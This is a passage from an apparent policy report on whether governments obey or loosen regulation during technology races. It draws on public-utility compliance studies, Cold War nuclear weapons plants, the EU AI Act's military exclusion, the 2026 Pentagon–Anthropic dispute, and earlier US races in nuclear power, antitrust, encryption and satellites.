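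The researchers who exposed Volkswagen needed only some measuring equipment and a car, which anyone could buy or rent. Nobody outside OpenAI can independently test a model that the company hasn't released. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, and METR and Redwood could study the attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted.

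## Whether governments obey rules that apply to them

Governments own power plants, hospitals and waterworks, and many environmental laws apply to a city's power plant just as they apply to a private one. Neither the government nor the company can change these laws alone, so comparing how well they comply is fairer than comparing companies that break rules with legislatures that repeal them.

### Public and private plants under the same law

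Konisky and Teodoro made this comparison with American records in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 percent of the utilities.

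A public hospital might break more rules because it is large or in a poor area rather than because a government owns it. The study therefore controlled for each facility's size, its violations and penalties in the previous year, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial makeup of its county. It also controlled for differences between states and between years and, for water utilities, the source of the water and the age of the system.

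Public facilities still broke the rules more often:

| Violation | Public facilities compared with private ones | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9 percent more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Serious air violations, often persistent | 20 percent more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14 percent more violations | 0.02 a year per utility |
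| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29 percent more violations | 0.18 a year per utility |

Regulators also seemed to treat public violators more gently. After an air violation, public and private facilities were almost equally likely to receive some kind of sanction, but public facilities were 20 percent less likely to pay a fine, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Public water utilities were about 3 percentage points less likely than private ones to face formal action, but that difference was not statistically significant.

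The gap in violations is smaller than the percentages suggest. Only about 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators in a typical year, so public ownership would add about ten serious violators per 1,000 facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large air polluter, the gap was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities differed too much to compare. Wallsten and Kosec had concluded in an earlier study of water utilities that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think that study's detailed results mostly agree with theirs. Governments seem to comply with these laws slightly less well than companies do.

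Most of the public facilities belonged to cities and counties, and the federal government owned only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals. The study is therefore mainly about local governments, while the claim about AI is mainly about national governments.

### Why a public agency might obey less

Konisky and Teodoro argue that public agencies and private companies face different consequences, both for obeying a rule and for breaking it. A private water company that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers, but a city utility has to persuade politicians to raise rates, and those politicians answer to voters.

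An agency also has less to lose than a company does by breaking the rule. Its customers usually can't switch to a competitor, and it has no share price that could fall. A regulator that fines a city takes money from the people it is trying to protect, and it can't realistically shut down the Navy or a city's only water supply.

Agencies have allies in the legislature too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted the Endangered Species Act while building the Tellico Dam. It lost in court, and Congress then exempted the dam. A private company can also lobby for an exemption, but Konisky and Teodoro expect agencies to succeed more often. If they are right, more of the agencies' disobedience goes unrecorded, because it no longer counts as a violation once the rule is relaxed.

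The part of this argument about punishment probably applies to AI. A regulator that hesitates to fine a city waterworks would hesitate even more to stop an army from using an AI system during a war.

The argument about costs applies less well to AI. The Pentagon is not short of money the way a small city is. Private utilities can pass on the cost of a rule because their competitors face the same rule, but an AI developer with Chinese competitors may be unable to do so. The developer also has far more to gain from a violation than a water company does. AI companies might therefore comply less than private utilities do, and the gap in compliance between companies and governments could shrink or reverse.

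Even where companies obey the rules better than governments, that isn't a reason to give them government work. Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatization can reduce accountability.

### The nuclear weapons plants

Rivalry with another state gives an agency a much stronger reason to ignore a rule than a tight water budget does. The best-documented American example is the plants that made the country's nuclear weapons.

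Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, commercial nuclear plants needed licenses, but the agency that built nuclear weapons set its own health and safety rules. For more than 40 years, the Department of Energy and its predecessors ran the weapons plants in secret and with almost no outside environmental oversight, according to *Sovereign Immunity and the National Nuclear Security Administration* (Schefski, Perkins and Werner, 2001). In 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine and xenon as part of an intelligence experiment. The government didn't disclose this for almost four decades, according to *Health and Safety* (1996), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office.

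In the 1970s Congress wrote environmental laws that explicitly covered federal facilities. The most important for the weapons plants was the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which regulates hazardous waste. The executive branch spent more than a decade arguing that the law didn't fully apply:

1. The Energy Department claimed that its weapons plants were exempt because outside inspectors and standards would conflict with national security. A federal court in Tennessee rejected this in 1984.
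2. The department then claimed an exemption for hazardous waste mixed with radioactive material, which was most of the waste at the plants. It gave in by 1987, after environmental groups sued and 70 members of Congress objected.
3. The Justice Department argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't order another federal agency to comply, because only the president could settle disputes between agencies. The EPA had already issued about 151 such orders without any objection from the Justice Department.
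4. The government argued that states couldn't fine it for past violations because of sovereign immunity, the doctrine that a government can't be sued or fined unless it consents. The Supreme Court agreed.

In the panel discussion *Regulation of Nuclear Materials* (Schroeder, McMillan and Reicher, 1992), Mark Schroeder, a deputy general counsel at the department, conceded that it was in "gross non-compliance". He blamed eight to ten years of "environmental neglect in favor of production priorities". This is unusually strong evidence, because an agency's lawyer has reason to play down its violations. Dan Reicher, an environmental lawyer on the same panel, counted more than 3,000 waste sites at 17 facilities.

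Schroeder still opposed state fines. He said the department couldn't clean up every site at once, so if 50 states could fine it, each would try to set its priorities. The fines, he said, would amount to a "grant program to the states". Trump makes a similar complaint about 50 different state regimes for AI, but in defense of start-ups rather than a government agency.

In 1992 Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies under the hazardous waste law. President George H. W. Bush signed it against the Energy Department's advice. Schefski and colleagues report that the raid on the federal treasury the department had predicted never happened. By 1999 a network of plants for treating mixed waste was running fairly smoothly.

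#### Whether the neglect helped

The United States spent more than $300 billion on researching, producing and testing nuclear weapons up to 1995. The Energy Department expected the cleanup to cost over $200 billion by 2070. Neglecting safety and the environment eventually slowed production as well. By the late 1980s, the resulting problems had made some plants almost impossible to run, and the department was closing them before the Cold War ended. This supports Abiri's view that giving up safety to win a race may not help win it.

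But the country had built its arsenal long before it had to pay most of these costs. An official who put production first in 1955 could expect someone else to clean up the groundwater. If AI races work the same way, large future costs may do little to restrain the officials who make the decision.

Outside enforcement could also have weakened again in 1999, when Congress moved the nuclear weapons plants into a new, partly independent agency. Congress made the change without hearings, after allegations of spying at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and during an inquiry into how China had obtained nuclear secrets. The association of state attorneys general warned that one vague clause might free the plants from state permits and fines. Congress's audit office disagreed, and leading sponsors insisted that they had not changed the environmental laws. The episode is weak evidence that fear of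 China relaxed the rules, but it shows how a law written quickly in response to a rival could relax them by accident.

### Two exemptions in more than 15 years

Presidents could lawfully free the weapons plants from most of these rules, because several environmental laws let the president exempt a federal facility when the "paramount interest" of the country or national security requires it. If rivalry makes governments relax rules, we would expect Cold War presidents to have used this power often.

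The audit office found only two exemptions in over 15 years. In October 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen in Puerto Rico from four laws so that it could house Cuban and Haitian refugees, which had nothing to do with an arms race. President Reagan renewed the exemption a year later. In September 1995 President Clinton exempted an Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, from the hazardous waste law's public disclosure requirements.

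Presidents therefore held firm on paper, but an agency that no inspector visited had little reason to ask them for an exemption. Exemptions usually lasted only a year or two, and the president had to report each one to Congress, so an agency that asked for one was admitting that it couldn't comply.

In 1996 the EPA still had no complete list of classified facilities and depended on other agencies to tell it they existed. According to GAO, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency had not been sending the EPA the environmental impact statements the law required. EPA officials assigned to review those statements didn't know whom to contact at either agency. An Air Force official who was supposed to check classified statements had rarely received any.

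At Groom Lake, former workers sued over the alleged mishandling of hazardous waste and the EPA's failure to inspect the base. The EPA then inspected it between December 1994 and March 1995. Six months later, Clinton issued an exemption that left the rules on handling waste in force but kept the public from checking whether the Air Force was following them.

Secrecy and weak oversight therefore probably let the weapons plants break the rules with little need for formal exemptions. The plants had spent years in gross non-compliance, but auditors could find no presidential exemption for them. Congress had also excluded some radioactive materials from the hazardous waste and clean water laws, so those materials needed no exemption.

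The small number of exemptions could also mean that agencies had begun to obey the rules. By 1996, the EPA and the states were inspecting the classified sites they knew about, and the Air Force had promised continued access to Groom Lake. The auditors relied mostly on unclassified conversations and couldn't rule out secret exemptions. For AI, we would learn little from a short list of official waivers unless we also knew how often outsiders inspected the military's work.

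### Military AI and the EU AI Act

European governments don't need waivers from the EU AI Act for their most sensitive systems. Article 2 excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what the system is used for rather than who owns it, so it also covers a targeting system that a private company builds for an army. If police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

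The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only military systems. National governments added an exemption for national security during the negotiations. They had a legal reason unrelated to the AI race, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Their armed forces also remain subject to other law, including the laws of war.

The exclusion isn't relaxation, because the Act never covered these uses. But it makes the Act nearly useless for testing whether governments obey AI rules under pressure from rivals. A European defense ministry can't violate a law that doesn't cover it, just as the Energy Department couldn't violate licensing rules that applied only to commercial reactors.

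The United States has some rules for military AI, including the testing requirement in Trump's June 2026 memorandum, but the president can revoke that requirement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Where the law sets few limits on military AI, a supplier can try to set limits by contract. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

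That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

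Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies began carrying out Trump's order within hours. They can evidently obey quickly when a superior gives the order, so the difficulty is mostly in getting them to obey limits that outsiders set.

#### What each side argued

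Hegseth mainly argued that a private company must not have a veto over military operations. The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and he believed elected officials should set those limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, added a security argument in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, and that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company for permission when they needed an exception to its limits.

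Amodei replied that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, but that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law wasn't written to address some of what AI makes possible, so a promise to act lawfully would offer little protection. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also presented evidence that it can't see how the military uses Claude, and can't change the model or shut it down once it is in place.

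#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Lin also held that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and it requires the secretary to find that milder measures aren't reasonably available. Nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. During the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. But on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had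 written to Amodei about a new contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she objected to it punishing the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25 under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It held, by two votes to one, that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

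The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Such deference makes it hard to enforce rules on governments when security is at stake.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

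#### What the dispute says about governments and rules

Lin's ruling is the clearest finding so far that a government broke binding rules in a dispute over AI. The appeals court's decision doesn't undo it, because the two courts applied different laws to different designations. But neither court decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, and Lin's order describes no evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude for either. Anthropic had no way to check, so its limits had the same weakness as environmental law at a secret weapons plant, because compliance depended on an agency that no outsider could observe.

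The Pentagon had worked under these limits for months without treating them as a security risk. It objected to letting someone else keep them in place. A contract term would have bound the Pentagon until Anthropic agreed to drop it, whereas "all lawful uses" would leave only limits that some part of the government can change.

It is less clear that the AI race was the reason. Michael's recorded complaints are about control over operations, Anthropic's statements to the press, and whether the military could trust the company. Even a government without a technological rival might refuse to let a supplier restrict its army.

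Competition between American companies strengthened the Pentagon's position. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's ties with the department broke down. A government can look for the supplier with the fewest conditions, much as companies can look for the country with the weakest rules.

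Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but a developer that watched the dispute does have a reason to drop its own limits on military use before an official asks. In that case, the pressure to loosen those limits would come from the government.

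## What governments did with regulation in earlier technology races

The AI race is only a few years old, so nobody knows whether governments will later restore the rules they loosen now. Older technology races are easier to judge because we know what happened next. In the second half of the twentieth century, American officials worried about foreign rivals in nuclear power, semiconductors, encryption and commercial satellites. In each case they changed the rules for private companies, sometimes loosening them and sometimes tightening them.

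### Civilian nuclear power

Until 1954, American companies couldn't build their own nuclear power plants. A 1946 law had given the government a monopoly on the technology and the fuel, and the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) managed it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) connects this monopoly to the start of the Cold War, when the United States wanted to keep its bomb technology to itself. Some of the most conservative politicians in Congress supported the monopoly, though they had fought big government all their careers.

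Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The country had no urgent need for the electricity, and Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, finds that the urgency to develop nuclear power came largely from fear of falling behind Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray described a "nuclear power race" and warned that "power hungry countries will gravitate toward the USSR if it wins".

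The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making nuclear weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. A private company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a license to run it. The AEC tried to write safety rules that wouldn't scare off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was "unnecessary regulation".

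The electricity companies were in less of a hurry than the government to build reactors, because reactors were expensive and few executives expected quick profits. In 1956 Congress narrowly defeated a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The bill's supporters argued that Britain and the Soviet Union were getting ahead in nuclear power. The AEC preferred private plants, so it needed companies to start building them soon.

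That year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway, by a vote of three to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who feared that waiting might delay "a very important program". When Michigan's governor asked for the panel's report, the AEC refused.

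Under the conditional permit, the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could run the reactor. The AEC had in effect postponed its own safety test until after construction, when it would be much harder to refuse approval.

#### The liability cap

Companies also worried about what they would owe after an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but probably too little for a disaster. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant it was building unless the government helped.

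In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage for nuclear accidents to the private insurance available and capped liability at the total, $560 million. If an accident did $1 billion of damage, victims could count on recovering little more than half of their losses unless Congress voted to pay more. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident would do. Walker considers the law mainly a way to promote nuclear power, although it also guaranteed victims some compensation.

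The same law made licensing stricter. Anderson was angry about the breeder permit, so he added amendments that required public hearings on every reactor application and made the safety panel's reports public. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the insurance.

#### Splitting the commission

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power for two decades. Utilities began ordering many large reactors in the mid-1960s, and between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff's caseload grew by about 600 percent while the staff grew by 50 percent. The average construction permit review took about a year in 1965 and over 18 months by 1970, and the industry complained bitterly.

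Small-scale experiments in late 1970 and early 1971 suggested that a reactor's emergency cooling might fail. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break that caused the simulated accident. The test model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the results were worrying but not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional oversight committee, partly because it feared licensing delays.

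In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The agency's next chairman, James Schlesinger, told the nuclear industry not to expect the AEC to keep fighting the industry's battles. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and in 1974 Congress split it into a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which only regulates.

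Safety concerns were only part of the reason for the split. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license reactors faster. In Walker's account, competition with the Soviet Union helps explain why Congress combined the two roles but not why it separated them. The liability cap remained in place after the split, and Congress has renewed it several times.

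Walker, who was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, doesn't think the AEC ignored safety. The agency used the best scientific advice available when it wrote its first rules, and adopted stricter radiation limits after a public controversy over fallout from bomb tests. But it considered the industry's growth more urgent. A government that wants to win a race can create new safety rules and still leave enforcement to officials who have an incentive to move quickly.

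### Joint research and competition from Japan

By the early 1980s, American officials were worried about competition from Japan, an ally. The United States had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors, including electronics, between 1965 and 1980, and Congress talked about Japan more than any other competitor when it debated joint research. In *Statement on Signing the Japanese Technical Literature Act of 1986*, Reagan (1986) named computers and semiconductors among the industries in which Japan had challenged America's lead.

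The rule was antitrust law, which protects consumers from companies that agree not to compete. A company that lost a private antitrust suit had to pay three times the damage it had done. Business leaders said this made them afraid to do research with competitors. Reagan (1983) argued in *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness* that in developing technology, "cooperation is necessary if American industry is to compete internationally".

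U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984) made three changes:

1. Courts could no longer treat joint research as automatically illegal. They had to judge whether it was reasonable, considering all its effects on competition.
2. A research venture that registered with the government would pay only the actual damage, plus interest, if it later lost a suit. For $10 million of harm, it would owe about $10 million instead of $30 million.
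3. Anyone who brought a frivolous suit against a venture had to pay its legal costs.

The law didn't protect competitors that used a venture to share prices or divide up production.

Wright's 1986 law journal article, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, describes the debate over the Act. Senator Dennis DeConcini complained that Japanese law let companies do joint research on computers, microelectronics and robots. Other members of Congress pointed to similar exemptions in Germany and France. This is close to the prediction of some race models that a government will lower its standard because a rival already has. The House passed its version 417 to 0, and the Senate passed its version 97 to 0.

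The evidence that antitrust law was holding American companies back was much weaker than the evidence that Japan was catching up. Justice Department officials told Congress that legal uncertainty was preventing joint ventures, but they couldn't name an example. The best-known venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas, had formed before the law changed. Its founders said that fear of lawsuits had made many companies hesitate, and a law firm did threaten the venture's members with a suit, but the members still invested $600 million. Several law professors argued that antitrust law already allowed this kind of research, but according to Wright, Congress essentially ignored them.

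The sponsors called the Act a clarification, though Wright points out that ending triple damages was a real change. It also applied well beyond semiconductors, to industries such as steel and cars. The Act was never reversed, and Congress's *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended the protection to joint production, again to strengthen American competitiveness "in world markets".

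### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. For years the State Department generally let companies export products with keys of no more than 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the FBI worried about terrorists and drug cartels using encryption.

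These limits left foreign customers with weak protection. In January 1997 someone broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. A 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years at the same speed, but within two years a privacy group showed that a large network of computers could break one in less than a day. American companies could legally sell stronger products at home, but most didn't want to make two versions, so the export limits affected American customers too.

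In late 1996 the Clinton administration let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. Under key recovery, a third party would keep a spare key that police could obtain with legal authorization. Companies could export products that already had key recovery with encryption of any strength.

In a 1996 order, the president said that encryption exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes this passage, which meant that officials didn't have to approve an export just because a foreign company could make the same sale. The government knew about the foreign competition and decided to keep restricting exports.

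The US government held firm on encryption export controls for less than three years. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. In March 1998, the American company Network Associates announced that a Swiss firm had built a version of its 128-bit encryption program from a published book. Network Associates couldn't export the software but could export the book, so it believed it had obeyed the law. Nvidia later used a similar workaround when it redesigned its chips.

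#### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

The administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. On September 16, 1999, it announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in all but seven countries, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The government would review each product once before it was sold. Companies and privacy groups criticized the draft rules, and the administration loosened them further before publishing the final version in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

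US officials disagreed about whether the new encryption policy was a relaxation. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said the policy "substantially relaxes export controls" so that American industry could compete fairly. She conceded that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said "it's not a relaxation". He denied that corporate pressure was behind the policy and said the Defense Department had written the first draft because its own networks needed strong encryption.

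American companies' complaints about lost sales were probably sincere, but the evidence was weak. The surveys counted foreign products but not how many customers bought them. A think tank's estimate that the American economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002 was only a forecast. Defenders of the controls said that few people used the foreign products.

The administration was also under pressure at home. A House bill to remove most of the controls had 257 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. By loosening the rules itself, the administration could keep some control. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) lists the controls it wanted to keep, including review before sale, reports after export and a say over sales to foreign governments. Hamre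 said the bills in Congress would have removed the review and the reports. Foreign competition alone therefore may not have been enough to change the policy.

To balance its looser export rules, the administration asked Congress to pass a bill that included $80 million for an FBI center to help police deal with encryption. Nobody introduced the bill in that Congress. The administration could loosen the rules without a vote, but it needed Congress to pass the bill.

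The controls that survived were mild. In fiscal year 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, processed 1,094 encryption license applications. It denied nine and returned another 243 without a decision.

### Commercial satellites

The United States both loosened and tightened its rules on satellite exports. In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellite exports from the State Department, which treated them as weapons, to the Commerce Department. *Senate Hearing 105-850* later examined whether this had put the country at risk. American companies were sending satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets, and much of what makes a rocket reliable also makes a missile reliable.

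After a launch failed, American companies helped investigate the cause. A congressional review found that companies had done such work without the required State Department licenses and had illegally given China technical information, according to The Space Review. The Congressional Research Service notes that in April 1998 The New York Times reported a Justice Department investigation of two companies, Loral and Hughes. If the congressional review was right, companies broke a binding rule and the government responded by making its rules stricter, which is the opposite of what people commonly claim will happen with AI.

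The same year, Congress passed *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, declaring that American business interests "must not be placed above United States national security interests". The State Department took over satellite licensing again on March 15, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Congress also took away the president's power to reclassify satellites, which became the only products with civilian uses that the law itself required the government to control as weapons.

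It isn't clear that the 1996 change caused the problem. CSIS notes that the violations mostly concerned the rocket rather than the satellite, although several people in Congress blamed the looser satellite rules.

#### Lost sales and a slow reversal

American manufacturers soon reported that they were losing business. They had won 75 percent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999 but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). Customers order few satellites, so a handful of contracts could have caused much of that drop. A later article in The Space Review reported a similar decline, from an average of 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent afterwards. It described the export rules as a significant cause but not the only one.

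Chinese operators bought from European and Israeli suppliers instead, and The Space Review estimated that this cost the American economy $1.5 billion to $3 billion. The stricter licensing can't explain all of this loss, because American sanctions had banned satellite exports to China since September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003). American companies would have lost sales there after that whichever department issued the licenses.

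In May 2011, State and Defense Department officials concluded that commercial communications satellites could, under certain conditions, be removed from the weapons list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The industry's trade association welcomed the finding that the risk was manageable, according to SatNews' *Satellite Industry Association (SIA)… Regulation Reformation (SatCom)* (2011).

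The president still couldn't change the classification until Congress restored that power at the start of 2013. By CSIS's count, commercial satellites had spent about another 15 years under the weapons rules. The reversal came more than a decade after manufacturers first complained, so commercial losses alone evidently don't make a government loosen its rules quickly.

### The four races compared

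| Technology | Rival | Change in the rules | Main reason officials gave | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Soviet Union and Britain | Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954 and capped liability in 1957 | Keeping America's lead and prestige, and encouraging investment | Congress split the AEC in 1974 but kept the cap |
| Semiconductors and other joint research | Japan | Congress reduced antitrust penalties in 1984 | Competing in world markets | Congress extended the law to production in 1993 |
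| Encryption | Foreign spies and criminals, then foreign software companies | The government kept strict export limits, then lifted most of them by 2000 | Security at first, competition later | The government loosened the rules further in late 2000 |
| Satellites | China's missile program, then European manufacturers | Congress tightened export rules in 1999 | National security | Congress allowed looser rules from 2013 |

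The table mostly shows officials keeping or tightening controls when they feared that a technology would leak to an enemy, and eventually loosening them when foreign companies were winning customers. The government monopoly of 1946 also fits this pattern, because Congress created it partly to protect nuclear secrets.

This pattern is of limited use for prediction because governments often have both fears at once. American encryption companies faced foreign competitors in both 1996 and 1999, but the government changed its mind only between those years. It may have done so partly because an export ban achieves less as more foreign companies sell the same product. The same two fears have pushed the United States both to tighten and to loosen its controls on AI chips.

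The fears also changed regulation at different speeds. The satellite rules became stricter 11 months after the first newspaper reports about Loral and Hughes, and took about 15 years to loosen. The 1984 antitrust change took only 21 months from the first bill to the president's signature, but voting for it didn't expose members of Congress to blame for a security breach. Who could change the rule also mattered. The Clinton administration could rewrite its encryption policy without Congress, but the 1998 satellite law prevented later presidents from changing the satellite rules on their own.

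Of the four cases, nuclear power fits the pattern least well, because the Soviet Union wasn't taking customers from American reactor companies in 1954. Officials mainly feared losing prestige and influence. But nuclear power is the only case in which the rules protected the public from accidents. Antitrust law protects consumers from high prices, and the encryption and satellite rules were meant to deny technology to foreigners. Nuclear power is therefore the only close precedent for whether governments will weaken AI safety tests.

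The early history of nuclear power partly supports the claim that governments relax regulation to win technology races. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted a weaker safety case than its advisers wanted because it was in a hurry, and Congress limited companies' liability for a nuclear disaster. But the government was also creating licensing rules for a private industry that had not existed before, and in 1957 it made those rules more open to public scrutiny.

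#### Why four cases can't give a rate

These four cases are famous because the government changed its rules. Races in which officials worried about a rival but left the rules alone get much less attention. Nobody has a complete list of races, so governments could have loosened their rules in all of them or, if there were 40, in only 10 percent. The cases can therefore show how a rival might affect regulation, but not how often it does.

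All four are also American, and a study of Japan or France might have found something different. Nor are they fully independent. The Clinton administration moved both commercial encryption and commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, and both industries argued that foreign competitors would take their customers.

#### How AI differs

In the 1950s the government had to persuade reluctant utilities to build reactors, and it owned the fuel they needed. AI developers have moved quickly with their own money, so a government that wants faster progress has less reason to offer them anything. Inspectors can also visit a reactor site during the years it takes to build, whereas a developer can release a new model in an afternoon.

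The antitrust case is about letting competitors work together. AI developers could use similar permission to speed up research or to agree on safety standards, so looser antitrust rules wouldn't necessarily make AI less safe.

Satellite exports are easy to count because satellites are large and have few buyers. An AI model's weights can be sent abroad over the internet in much less time than it takes to move a satellite to a launch site. But the chips used to train the model are physical goods, so controls on them are more like the satellite rules.

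Encryption is the closest match for AI models, since both are software that people can copy easily. If foreign developers publish models as good as American ones, American companies can argue, as encryption companies did in the 1990s, that the rules only lose them customers. But a small team could write a strong encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Fewer countries can therefore supply a substitute, so export limits on AI have a better chance of working for a while. The encryption limits also never restricted what Americans could use at home, so their removal is weak evidence of whether a government would drop a safety test that applies to every model its own citizens use.

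## What the United States and the European Union have done since 2025

When President Trump took office in January 2025, the American federal government had few binding AI rules, and he revoked the main one on his first day. Since then his administration has mostly tried to weaken state AI rules. The European Union already had a detailed AI law, but its heaviest duties had not yet taken effect. The EU postponed those duties in July 2026, less than a week before the first would have applied. It kept its rules for general-purpose models, however, and gained the power to enforce them.

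### The American record

These are the main American acts, apart from export controls:

| Date | Act | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's AI order | Repeal |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws | Failed override |
| July 2025 | The White House published its AI Action Plan | Possible non-enforcement, and pressure on states |
| December 2025 | Trump signed an order against state AI laws | Attempted override |
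| December 2025 | New York enacted a law on frontier developers | Tightening |
| June 2026 | Trump ordered a program of voluntary model testing | No binding rule |
| July 2026 | Illinois required audits of large frontier developers | Tightening |
| September 2026 | Six companies signed the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment |
| October 2026 | Trump created the Super Intelligence Force | None |

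Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is the only federal act here that certainly relaxed a binding rule. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded it through another order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

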